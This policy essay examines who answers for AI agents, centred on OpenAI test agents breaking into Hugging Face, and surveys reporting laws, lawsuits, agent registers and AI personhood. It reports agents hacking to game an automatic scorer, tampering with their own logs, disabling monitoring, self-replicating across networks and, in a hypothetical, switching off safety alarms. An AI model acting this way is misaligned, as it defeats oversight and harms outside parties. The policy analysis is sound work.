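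Once OpenAI knew about the break-in, it took about a day to report it, which is quick by the standards of other industries. A European aircraft company has 72 hours to report a possible danger after identifying it, and a drug company has 15 days to report a serious reaction. OpenAI failed earlier, when its monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. The events leading up to the attack had begun in May, and OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A deadline that starts on discovery gives a company no reason to look for problems, so a scheme for AI agents would need a separate duty to monitor them.

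Hugging Face would have had trouble tracing the attack to OpenAI on its own. The agents ran part of the attack from a system that belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a company that hosts other businesses' software. Anyone tracing the attack back from Hugging Face might have reached that customer first. Early reports suggested that the agents had broken into Modal itself, and Hugging Face had to clarify that they had not.

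The accounts of the agents' motive also differ. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the attack at OpenAI's request, found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate.

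The agents' reasons would not count under a rule like the one in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which ignores the mental state of its imaginary human driver. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and a regulator could still use records like these to decide what a person in the agents' position would have known. It would need to treat them with care because the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions.

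### What OpenAI had to do and what it chose to do

OpenAI appears to have taken the early steps without an order from any regulator. Legal demands followed over the next four months.

| Step | Date in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that its models were responsible | 21 July | OpenAI's own decision |
| Shutting down the prototype that led the attack | By 28 July | OpenAI's own decision |
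| Notifying the owners of other affected services | Promised by 28 July | OpenAI's own promise |
| Preserving evidence | Early August | A demand from 15 state attorneys general |
| Answering Alabama's investigators | From August | A subpoena |
| Publishing its findings alongside an outside review | 26 August | OpenAI's own decision |
| Answering California's investigators | From 30 September | A subpoena |
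| Changing its practices under a court order | Not yet | California's lawsuit |

Data breach laws were of little help, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people. They rest on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who will not report the breach. In this case, the duty to notify fell on Hugging Face, the victim.

California's 2025 law on the most advanced models probably came closest to requiring a report from OpenAI. It gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about both conditions, since OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their honesty.

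The demand to preserve evidence covered everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). The demand was a letter, not a court order, but American companies must normally keep relevant evidence once they can expect a lawsuit, and after the letter it would have been hard for OpenAI to claim that it had not expected one. Within weeks Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further and announced a subpoena over what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

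When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides how much to disclose. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the trouble had started in May. OpenAI's 37-page report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the others may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company could check until the state started asking questions. Roche, the drug company with 80,000 unread reports, also disclosed more after inspectors arrived.

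### Agents that nobody had released

An internal prototype led the attack, and OpenAI was running its models without the safeguards it uses for public products. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved, the same month. If accountability had depended on market release, OpenAI might have been accountable for the public version of Sol but not for the prototype or for anything that happened during the test.

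Officials have sometimes blurred the distinction between released and unreleased models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the prototype was never meant for release. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

Other industries have separate rules for testing. Medicines law requires each clinical trial to have a sponsor who answers for it, long before any company holds a marketing authorisation. When Uber tested a self-driving car in Arizona, prosecutors could charge the operator in the driving seat, although that was arguably unfair. By contrast, an agent test may run hundreds of agents overnight with nobody watching any one of them.

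A scheme for agents could name the company that runs the test as the accountable entity and make its duties start when an agent first has tools that could harm outsiders if it escaped. The threshold is hard to set, because a student who tests a small agent on a laptop should not need a compliance department, but a test with 700 capable agents clearly needs one. The threshold could reasonably be based on computing power or hacking ability, though a company might not know an agent's hacking ability until it had run the test.

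### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The complaint relies on two broad areas of state law: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge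 that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

Pusateri may well be right that other labs have the same problem, which is a good argument for a rule that covers all of them. But it does little to excuse the company whose agents broke into someone else's servers.

California is accusing OpenAI of its own misconduct, including poor monitoring and false assurances. The suit does not rely on attribution as Britain uses it for self-driving cars, where the company answers for a red light because the car ran it. The state therefore argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If OpenAI persuades the court that it could not have foreseen the attack and that its public statements were honest, much of the case could fail, even though nobody disputes that its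 agents carried out the attack.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. With two defendants, that is $5,000 per violation, and the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted each person who had relied on a misleading promise about safety, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion.

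The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants binding orders to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance. Such orders would be corrective action, unlike the award in the Air Canada chatbot case.

### The case for leaving it to the courts

California's suit shows the advantages of relying on courts. It required no new law about escaped agents, because existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances were broad enough for the state to try using them. The state did not have to wait for an injured customer to sue. Its investigators could demand documents, and they apparently learned of about 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. A judge will hear OpenAI's side before ordering anything and can fit the order to what went wrong.

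A legislature that names an accountable entity in advance has to guess. It might choose the developer and then find that most breaches come from careless deployers, or it might write detailed duties for today's agents that make little sense in three years. The White House has shown some preference for light regulation. It was pursuing voluntary cooperation on the day the 15 states sent OpenAI their demand, according to Park, writing for the news site Forkast.

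However, a victim has to find out whom to sue. On 16 July, Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in and presumably a strong legal claim, but no defendant. American courts often let a plaintiff sue an unnamed person and then demand records that might identify them. Here, the records might have led first to Modal's customer, whose system the agents had misused. Hugging Face found out within five days because OpenAI made the information public.

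Another company might have kept quiet. If the only consequence of a breach is a possible lawsuit, a company that finds traces of its agents in someone else's servers has a reason to say nothing, since an admission would be evidence against it. OpenAI may have disclosed the breach because it expected the truth to come out anyway, or because it thought disclosure was right. A legal duty to report, with a heavier penalty for concealment than for the breach itself, would give even companies with worse motives a reason to disclose.

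Courts are also slow. California took 126 days after the attack ended just to file its suit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. The department could act that fast because Cruise needed a permit, whereas OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to run its test.

The courts would find it harder still if several companies were involved. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. If a security consultancy had rented OpenAI's model, built its own agents and run the same test, OpenAI could blame the consultancy's test environment, and the consultancy could say it had no way of knowing what the model would do. California's Assembly Bill 316 would not stop them from blaming each other, and Hugging Face might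 pay lawyers for years to find out which was right.

Even if the law had named OpenAI as the accountable entity in advance, Hugging Face would still need a court to settle a disputed claim for compensation. But naming an entity can help during the first week only if it happens before the attack.

### Britain's cyber bill

Britain had a bill in progress that could have covered part of this. The Lords held its second reading, the first general debate, on 14 July, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The attack had ended the day before, and nobody in the chamber could have known about it yet.

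The bill updates regulations from 2018 that make certain organisations responsible for protecting the computer systems behind essential services. These organisations include energy suppliers, hospitals, water companies, transport operators and some digital businesses, such as cloud providers. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, the bill would add larger data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that control large amounts of electricity demand. Twelve regulators oversee the rules, and they could also designate critical suppliers, whose failure would disrupt an essential service.

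These organisations would have to report more kinds of incident, including those that could have a significant impact but have not yet had one. An initial notification would be due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. They would have to inform the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber attacks, at the same time.

Suppose a water company in Kent uses an AI agent to plan pump maintenance. A small firm in Bristol built the agent on an American developer's model. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, an engineer notices that the agent has switched off the alarms at a treatment works to finish a job sooner. The water is safe, but switching off the alarms could have put it at risk. If the incident meets the bill's threshold, the water company must notify its regulator by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and send the fuller report by 9 a.m. on Friday. The Bristol firm has no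 duty to the regulator unless a regulator has designated it a critical supplier.

The bill therefore makes the deployer the accountable entity, at least initially. This makes sense for speed, because the water company knows about the alarms first. But the company may be unable to repair the agent, much as the generic drug makers in *PLIVA* could not change their labels.

### The new clause on AI

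In October the government decided to strengthen the bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering how the regime could deal better with AI cyber attacks and loss of control. Narayan mentioned finding and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risks across organisations, and understanding AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them. The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies".

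The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, and secondary legislation and consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. So the clause would provide the powers, but ministers would settle much of the practical detail later, in regulations.

Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), which criticises the clause, gives the fullest account of what those powers might be. It lists inspecting AI companies, testing their platforms, making developers test their own models, and imposing sanctions on those that refuse. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if the developer was abroad.

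Smith objects that such broad powers deserve more scrutiny. The Commons had passed the bill in June and the Lords had finished examining it in committee in September, so the clause arrived at the last stage for substantial amendments. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair, because Parliament usually gives regulations less attention than bills, and the choice of who must answer for an AI agent is too important to leave mostly to regulations.

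Smith also objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose access to them if it regulates too heavily. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These cases predate the clause, so they don't measure its effect, but they suggest that developers sometimes hold models back from smaller markets. A developer that wanted to sell to British power stations would probably accept an inspection.

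The bill might still have missed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was the source of the attack, which did not interrupt an essential service in Britain. Even if a regulator had designated OpenAI as a critical supplier to a water company, the bill's original reporting duties concern disruption to the services that customers rely on, and a test that went wrong elsewhere might not count. The near-miss reporting that Narayan described could cover such incidents, but only if the regulations require a supplier to report what its agents do to third parties as well as to its customers.

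The government planned to bring in the incident reporting duties and the rules on critical suppliers through secondary legislation after the bill became law, and to give companies time to prepare.

### Four regulators, and the banks

On 8 October, without waiting for the bill, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*).

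Data protection law has an advantage over a scheme based on market release, because it can also apply to tests that involve personal data. It already requires organisations to answer for how they use that data. But an agent that broke into a server containing only software would largely fall outside the law. The ICO had found nobody in breach when it announced its enquiries. It acknowledged that developers' training methods make compliance technically difficult, and it opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which will inform guidance and a statutory code.

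On 30 October the ICO issued a joint statement with the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The four regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators plan to cooperate as more people use them. According to the DRCF (2026), the regulators wrote to ministers in November, setting out what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market.

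This helps with the false sales deadline, because the competition authority can pursue the retailer under consumer law without first deciding whether the agent or a human invented the deadline. But it does not make one company answerable for everything the agent does. If the same agent also leaked customers' addresses and gave bad advice about credit, three of the four regulators could contact the retailer, and each might want a different company to fix the part it regulates.

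The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in financial services. These expectations are useful to technology companies, but they do not designate one accountable company, so a bank and its supplier could still disagree about who should have stopped a payment.

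The British banks that have blocked AI agents are understandably cautious while responsibility remains unsettled. A British bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. If a customer tells an agent to spend up to £100 on a coat and it spends £900, the customer could reasonably say that they never authorised the payment. The bank saw the right login details but could not see the £100 limit. Although it earned only a few pence on the payment, it might have to refund the £900 and then try to recover it from a retailer or agent builder that denies responsibility.

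If the law named the company accountable for the agent, the bank would at least know whom to contact, provided it could also tell which agent had made the payment. It would still need a rule on who bears the loss. Until then, blocking agents protects the bank, but it may encourage customers to share their passwords with agents. An agent buying an expensive coat would then look to the bank like an ordinary customer.

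## Registers of AI agents and companies run by AI

Banks that block all AI agents do so largely because they cannot tell who sent an agent or how much that person allowed it to spend. Two groups of proposals would supply this information. One would link each agent to a record of the person or company responsible for it. The other would put agents in charge of a new kind of company, which would own the money they spend and pay for the harm they cause.

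### Singapore and the internet's address book

On 4 November 2026 a Singapore MP, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry in which a bank or shop could check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. The minister who replied, Jasmin Lau, supported the aim but did not commit to the registry, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," Lau said. The government's technology agency is already building a smaller register to help public bodies track the agents they use and the officers responsible for them. This is easier than a national registry because the government chooses the agents and employs the officers, while a national registry would also have to cover agents from unknown parties.

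Singapore is also exploring whether the domain name system, the internet's address book, could identify agents. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen competing designs from engineers elsewhere. Some only help one computer find another's agent. One called DNSid would tie each agent to a responsible party, even after the agent's domain name changes hands. Another, from the Groundmark project, needs no central register. The agent signs each request, and an identity service vouches for the agent's operator and discloses how it checked.

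That disclosure is valuable because an agent's identifier is of little use if nobody has checked who is behind it. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* notes in the rest of its title that companies that sell domain names also have a commercial interest in the answer.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, set out a much more detailed scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Every agent that does anything of consequence would have an entry in an official register, linked to at least one identified legal person. The entry would hold a unique identifier and a history of the agent's legal status, including its registration, any change of owner and any withdrawal of its authority. The agent's permissions and the record of its acts would be kept in a separate private system, called the control plane.

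| Who or what | Its job |
|---|---|
| Registrar | Holds the responsible person's identity and keeps the public entry |
| Control plane | Keeps the agent's permissions and the record of its acts, and sends out withdrawals of authority |
| Legal interlock, a program attached to the agent | Confirms that the running agent is the registered one, then checks each act before it happens |
| The company dealing with the agent | Checks the agent's digital credential before doing business with it |

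If the retailer in the shopping example capped discounts at 20%, the interlock would block its agent from offering 30%. Software cannot easily check whether a deadline is false, so Blycha and colleagues would let the retailer write that rule in ordinary language and appoint a human reviewer or another AI model to apply it. The scheme would therefore identify who is accountable for a false deadline more reliably than it would prevent one.

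Members of the public could look up an agent but would not see the responsible person's name. The registrar would disclose the name only as the law allows, and a company dealing with the agent would learn it from the agent's credential. Withholding the name protects commercial secrets, but it is an odd choice for a register about accountability. By contrast, Britain's register of self-driving vehicles has to name the responsible company. Someone harmed by an agent that never showed them a credential would have to ask the registrar for the name, and might have to argue for its disclosure.

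The scheme also allows more than one responsible person. The register could record that the model maker controls the model and the retailer controls the permissions, so that each answers for its own part. That seems fair, but a regulator that doesn't yet know which part failed still has to choose between the companies. A legislature that wanted one accountable entity would have to add a rule for which company the regulator contacts first.

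A government could run the register itself or accredit someone else to do it. Blycha and colleagues sensibly insist that the registrar be independent of every company that builds or deploys agents. They are less strict about the technical rules. The company Nooriam developed the scheme's two open protocols and currently maintains them, though they suggest that an independent standards body could take over. A government should probably require that before making registration compulsory, because otherwise Nooriam would help decide whose software qualifies.

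### What an unregistered agent would lose

An unregistered agent could still run, but registered companies would refuse to deal with it. A bank could adopt this rule for its own customers' agents without waiting for a new law or for other banks. Each company that did so would give agents' owners another reason to register. A legislature could also require registration, much as it does for companies before they trade and for cars before they use public roads.

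Agents can copy themselves or create other agents to do part of a job, but the scheme requires permission for this. The new agent must have its own entry, attached to its creator's, before it does anything. Its permissions can't exceed its creator's, so an agent that may spend £500 could create a helper that may spend £100 but not one that may spend £1,000. If the owner withdraws the first agent's authority, every agent below it loses authority too. The same legal person is accountable for all of them, including helpers that existed for only a few seconds.

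This would do much to solve the problem Mukherjee and Chang described, in which one agent launches many others that copy protected material. But it works only if the agent creates its helpers through software that enforces the rule. Anyone can run a copy of a freely available model on their own computer and never register it. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which such a model spread to all eight machines on a network in four trials out of five. The researchers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks, but it shows that a model can carry out the copying itself.

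Refusing unregistered agents is also useless against agents that never ask for access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke in without presenting credentials, and nobody traced them to OpenAI for a week. A register is good for helping a bank tell honest customers' agents from unknown ones. It does much less to prevent break-ins, which Blycha and colleagues accept are a matter for network security.

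They admit several other limits. Badly drafted permissions could do more harm than they prevent. A human can approve an agent's request without reading it. When two companies' agents deal with each other, the system usually compares their records only after the deal is done. If the deal harms an outsider, the companies' contract does not help that person, who must rely on the ordinary law of compensation.

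The scheme is also untested. Blycha and colleagues describe their strongest statements about preventing failures as design claims, which still need a formal specification. They are running simulations on a supercomputer but have not published figures. They expect the benefit to grow with the share of agents that register, so the first companies to join would bear the costs while getting the least protection.

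### Which human, and which AI?

The purpose of a register is to identify the human or company behind an agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this "thin" identity and argue that it is not enough.

One paper begins with a story set in 2030. You let an AI agent speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and recruits a group of cheap agents to look for nearby networks. Three months later two FBI agents knock on the door, because your home has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

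Thin identity would let the FBI identify the person or company behind that approval, while "thick" identity would let it identify the particular AI, meaning a lasting unit with a consistent set of goals. Thick identity is difficult to establish because agents have no bodies to count. The seventeen copies might share one goal or have started to pursue different ones, and a single agent might change its model, instructions and memory until nothing of the original is left.

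Arbel and colleagues want thick identity so that the law can influence agents directly. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Courts may hold Walmart responsible if it encouraged the killing or could easily have stopped it, but it would be absurd if they could not also punish the employee. Similarly, a user may take every reasonable care and still be unable to predict what an agent will do, so making that user pay would not prevent the next incident.

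This argument is good for deterrence but much weaker for regulation. You could not have predicted that your home network would connect to a defence contractor's, but you could disconnect it once the FBI told you. Thin identity is enough for a regulator that wants someone to stop a breach and correct its cause. Thick identity becomes important if agents do so much damage, so quickly, that correcting them afterwards is too late.

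### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property and make contracts, and people could sue it. Its owners would have to disclose who they are and publicly record any sale, which many American states do not require of ordinary limited liability companies.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could issue more limited keys to other AI agents. One key might let an agent view network settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. Any act signed with one of these keys would legally be the company's own. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the scope of their job, but an A-corp could not argue this about an agent, because the law would not recognise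 the agent as a separate actor.

The A-corp is supposed to be answerable because it owns the money and, above all, the computing power that its agents need, whatever they are trying to achieve. If the A-corp breaks the law, a court can take some of both. This is meant to deter even an agent that doesn't fear punishment or care about the law, as long as it can work out that it will achieve less with less computing power.

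Arbel and colleagues derive thick identity from this. A manager with something to lose will give powerful keys only to agents that share its goals. Managers that choose badly will waste their companies' money until the companies fail. The surviving A-corps should behave like single actors with steady goals, so nobody has to work out how many agents are inside.

The argument depends heavily on the agent having a goal that a later penalty can frustrate. If the shopping agent's only goal is to sell 500 coats by Sunday, a fine in March doesn't affect that goal. Competition between companies is also less selective than it sounds, because when an A-corp fails, its AI model survives, and the owner can put the same model in charge of a new company with the same instructions.

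The keys also have a weakness. An act without a valid signature is not legally the company's, so an agent planning a break-in has a reason not to sign. Investigators might still trace the break-in through the computing power it used, and a human who carelessly built or used the agent could still be liable. But investigators would again be looking for a human after the event, which the A-corp was meant to avoid.

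### Is the AI a legal person after all?

A company run by AI is formally a legal person, as companies already are, and the AI agents inside it have no legal standing of their own. Arbel and colleagues say that their case is practical and does not depend on whether an AI is conscious.

Their aims come closer to personhood than this suggests. They say that the law will have to give AI systems duties, licences and penalties of their own. In a footnote they write that consciousness would be "an additional reason" to treat AI systems as legal persons, which implies that they already consider the practical argument a reason to do so. Delaware law, which many American companies choose, also requires a company's directors to be human, and the A-corp removes that safeguard.

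An AI manager resembles an employee with a lot of discretion if the company's owners can cancel its key and close the company whenever they like. If the owners cannot dismiss it, the AI controls property, makes contracts and answers to nobody, and it makes little difference that the company is the legal person.

Argentina may test a version of this. On 29 May 2026, its government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, an article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. President Javier Milei defended the idea in the Financial Times. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

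Arbel and colleagues think Harari is right about the bill but wrong about A-corps. The bill would make an automated company carry the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay for the harm its agents cause. But it would not require a register of agents, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might never find out which company to sue. With those additions, they say, personhood becomes a "leash". The additions address the worry about anonymity, but an AI running a fully transparent company could still gain power by buying up its competitors or paying for lobbyists.

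The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would be most useful to criminals. He also expected them to move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can control access to American markets and to computing power. Such controls may work on a company that needs a data centre, but probably not on one whose agent runs on a laptop.

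### Companies that fail and reappear

An A-corp could also be a cheap way for its owner to avoid paying for harm its agent causes. Suppose an owner puts $5,000 into one, and its agent misleads 20,000 customers at an average cost of $10 each, or $200,000 in total. Even if a court takes everything the owner put in, the customers recover only 2.5% of that. The owner loses $5,000 and can start again the following week with a new company and the same model and instructions.

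Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, meaning that they normally lose only what they invested. Courts could pursue an owner's other money if the owner had underfunded the company, used it for fraud, mixed its money with their own or ordered the wrongdoing. Other owners would keep the rest of their money. Arbel and colleagues accept this because a larger bill would not have prevented the harm, though the 20,000 customers might disagree.

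Courts may also be slow to decide that a company is underfunded. Arbel and colleagues cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case in which a taxi hit a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. Its owner allegedly had nine more companies like it. The court held that this was not enough to make the owner pay personally, and that it was up to the legislature to raise the compulsory insurance if it was too low.

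A legislature could do that for A-corps from the start by requiring each company to keep a minimum amount of capital, buy insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside for claims. Blycha and colleagues report that the legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed a register with three levels, the highest of which requires a bond. The amount should depend on what the agent can do. A $200,000 bond would be far too large for an agent that orders one family's groceries and far too small for one that trades shares for a million customers.

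An insurer would scrutinize an agent before covering it and charge more for a reckless one. But insurers have little claims history for judging the risk. Insurance also undermines the argument about computing power, because the agent keeps its resources if the insurer pays for the harm. Making the company pay the first part of every claim would preserve some of the incentive to avoid harm.

Neither capital nor insurance makes anyone repair the agent or stops the owner of a failed company from starting another. A regulator could refuse to register a new A-corp if its owner's last one had left claims unpaid or a dangerous fault uncorrected. Disclosing owners makes this possible, though some owners would have a friend or relative sign in their place. This rule would do more for accountability than thick identity, because it applies to the human who keeps starting the companies.

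### A ship, a river and an agent without an owner

All of this assumes a human owner exists. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

They argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant because it is useful, and that we should not try to settle whether such an agent "really is" a person. A society can split the bundle, for example by making an agent subject to penalties without giving it a vote, or by letting it make contracts without deciding that it is conscious. But they insist that the agent be "addressable", meaning people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it.

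Leibo and colleagues use the ship as their main example. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. They also point to New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 to recognise the local Māori people's obligations towards it, so personhood can protect something as well as make it answerable.

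This kind of legal personhood is a tool, and nobody has to solve the problem of consciousness before using it. But the comparison with ships works better for an agent's money than for its software. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while a court that seizes one copy of an agent may leave another running. Courts may not need a new kind of legal person to seize the money, because American courts already hear forfeiture cases against property itself.

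It would be better to prevent agents from becoming ownerless. Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, nobody could register an agent without an owner, and an agent that lost contact with its responsible person would eventually lose its credential. It could then no longer pay a registered hosting company for its servers. This would not stop an agent that had found an unregistered host, so the approach of Leibo and colleagues might be worth keeping as a fallback for such agents.

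Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho has barred it since 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah has forbidden its public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood since 2024. Idaho's law also covers animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's covers bodies of water, so neither state could make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui.

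The bans on AI personhood have a sensible purpose, because a company might otherwise try to pass its liability to an agent with no money. They hardly restrict a regulator, since a register only needs a human being or an ordinary company behind each agent. It is unclear whether they would block an A-corp, since a company is already a legal person and the bans do not obviously stop it from letting an AI make its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed this more directly by proposing to bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers.

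## What the cases share, and how their duties would fit AI agents

Before an AI agent can be registered, someone has to decide which company should be accountable for it. The schemes for medicines, aircraft, vehicles, trading and high-risk AI each specify who is accountable in their own field.

| | Medicines (EU) | Aircraft (EU) | Self-driving cars (Britain) | Driverless cars (California) | Automated trading (US) | High-risk AI (EU) |
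|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable entity | Marketing authorisation holder | Type certificate holder | Authorised self-driving entity | Maker of the driving technology | Broker whose code is on the order | Provider |
| Trigger | Suspected harm | Possible unsafe condition | Conduct that would be an offence by a human driver | Alleged traffic violation, crash or complaint | An order that fails the checks, or inadequate checks | Serious incident, or failure to meet the Act |
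| Monitoring | Continuous, under a qualified person | Collecting and analysing reports | By the government, and by the company under rules still to come | Police notices and company crash reports | Checks before each order and surveillance after each trade | A written plan for the system's whole life |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days if serious, otherwise 90 | 72 hours | Not yet set | 72 hours to forward a notice, or 24 if urgent | None in the market access rule | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in the gravest cases |
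| Corrective power | New warning, restriction or suspension | Binding order to inspect, change or restrict | Compliance notice or suspension | Limits on the permit, or suspension | The broker blocks the order | Repair, withdrawal or recall |
| Sanction | Up to 5% of EU turnover for EU-wide authorisations | Loss of the certificate | Fine or loss of authorisation | Loss of the permit, but no fine for a notice | Penalty set case by case | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
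| If the entity vanishes | Nobody inherits its duties | Owners may get restricted permission to fly | The government can switch off self-driving | No successor under the notice rules | Its customers' programs lose access to the market | The deployer reports incidents, but nobody inherits repairs |

In all six schemes, a regulator can act against a company over something that nobody at the company decided to do. In five of them, that company can change the product or its warnings. Under the trading rule, the company is the broker, which may know nothing about a customer's program but can cut off the program's access to the market.

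The provisions for an accountable entity that disappears are the weakest because, outside trading, the product can stay in use when nobody has a duty to repair it. A scheme for AI agents could require the accountable entity to deposit its code and instructions with an independent custodian, so that another company could take over. American aviation law similarly lets the FAA release the engineering data for an abandoned design, but only after a long delay.

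### Medicines and aircraft compared

A drug company must report a suspected reaction before anyone knows whether the drug caused it, while an aircraft company reports once its engineers have identified a possible danger. This difference makes sense because one patient's illness is very little evidence about a drug, but an engineer can examine a cracked bracket under a microscope, and one crack may be enough to show that the design is weak.

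AI agents resemble both. A single transcript can prove that an agent refused a customer a lawful refund, but not how often the agent does this or whether the cause is the model, the instructions or an oddly worded request. The medicines rule is therefore the better guide to when the time limit should start, because it doesn't let the company investigate the cause first. The aviation limits are a better guide to how long the company should have, since an agent could repeat its mistake thousands of times in 15 days. One report could cover all similar breaches, so that the regulator isn't flooded with trivial reports.

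The two industries also correct their products differently. A drug company can't change much about the drug itself, because a different molecule would be a different medicine. It changes the label instead, and thousands of doctors then have to read and follow the new warning. An aircraft company can redesign a faulty bracket, and a directive can require every airline to fit the new one.

Agent builders can also respond to a fault with a warning or a redesign, and may be tempted by whichever is cheaper. They can send retailers a notice not to let the agent handle returns, which is like a new label, or change the agent's instructions, which is like a new design and works even in shops where nobody reads notices. A regulator should accept a notice only as a stopgap. It should also expect the builder to test the new design, because a hurried update can introduce another fault.

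Medicines law gives one holder most of the safety duties, whereas aviation law divides them by function. A single holder is easier to find and can't wait for someone else to act. Dividing the duties gives each task to a company able to do it, but also lets the companies blame each other. Neither arrangement helps much if a company ignores information it already has on file, as Roche did, or keeps quiet about a fault, as Boeing did.

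For AI agents, one company should be the regulator's first contact, but the company that runs the agent and the company that supplies the model should each have separate duties. Britain's self-driving law already divides duties this way between the self-driving entity and the licensed operator.

### Model maker, agent builder or deployer?

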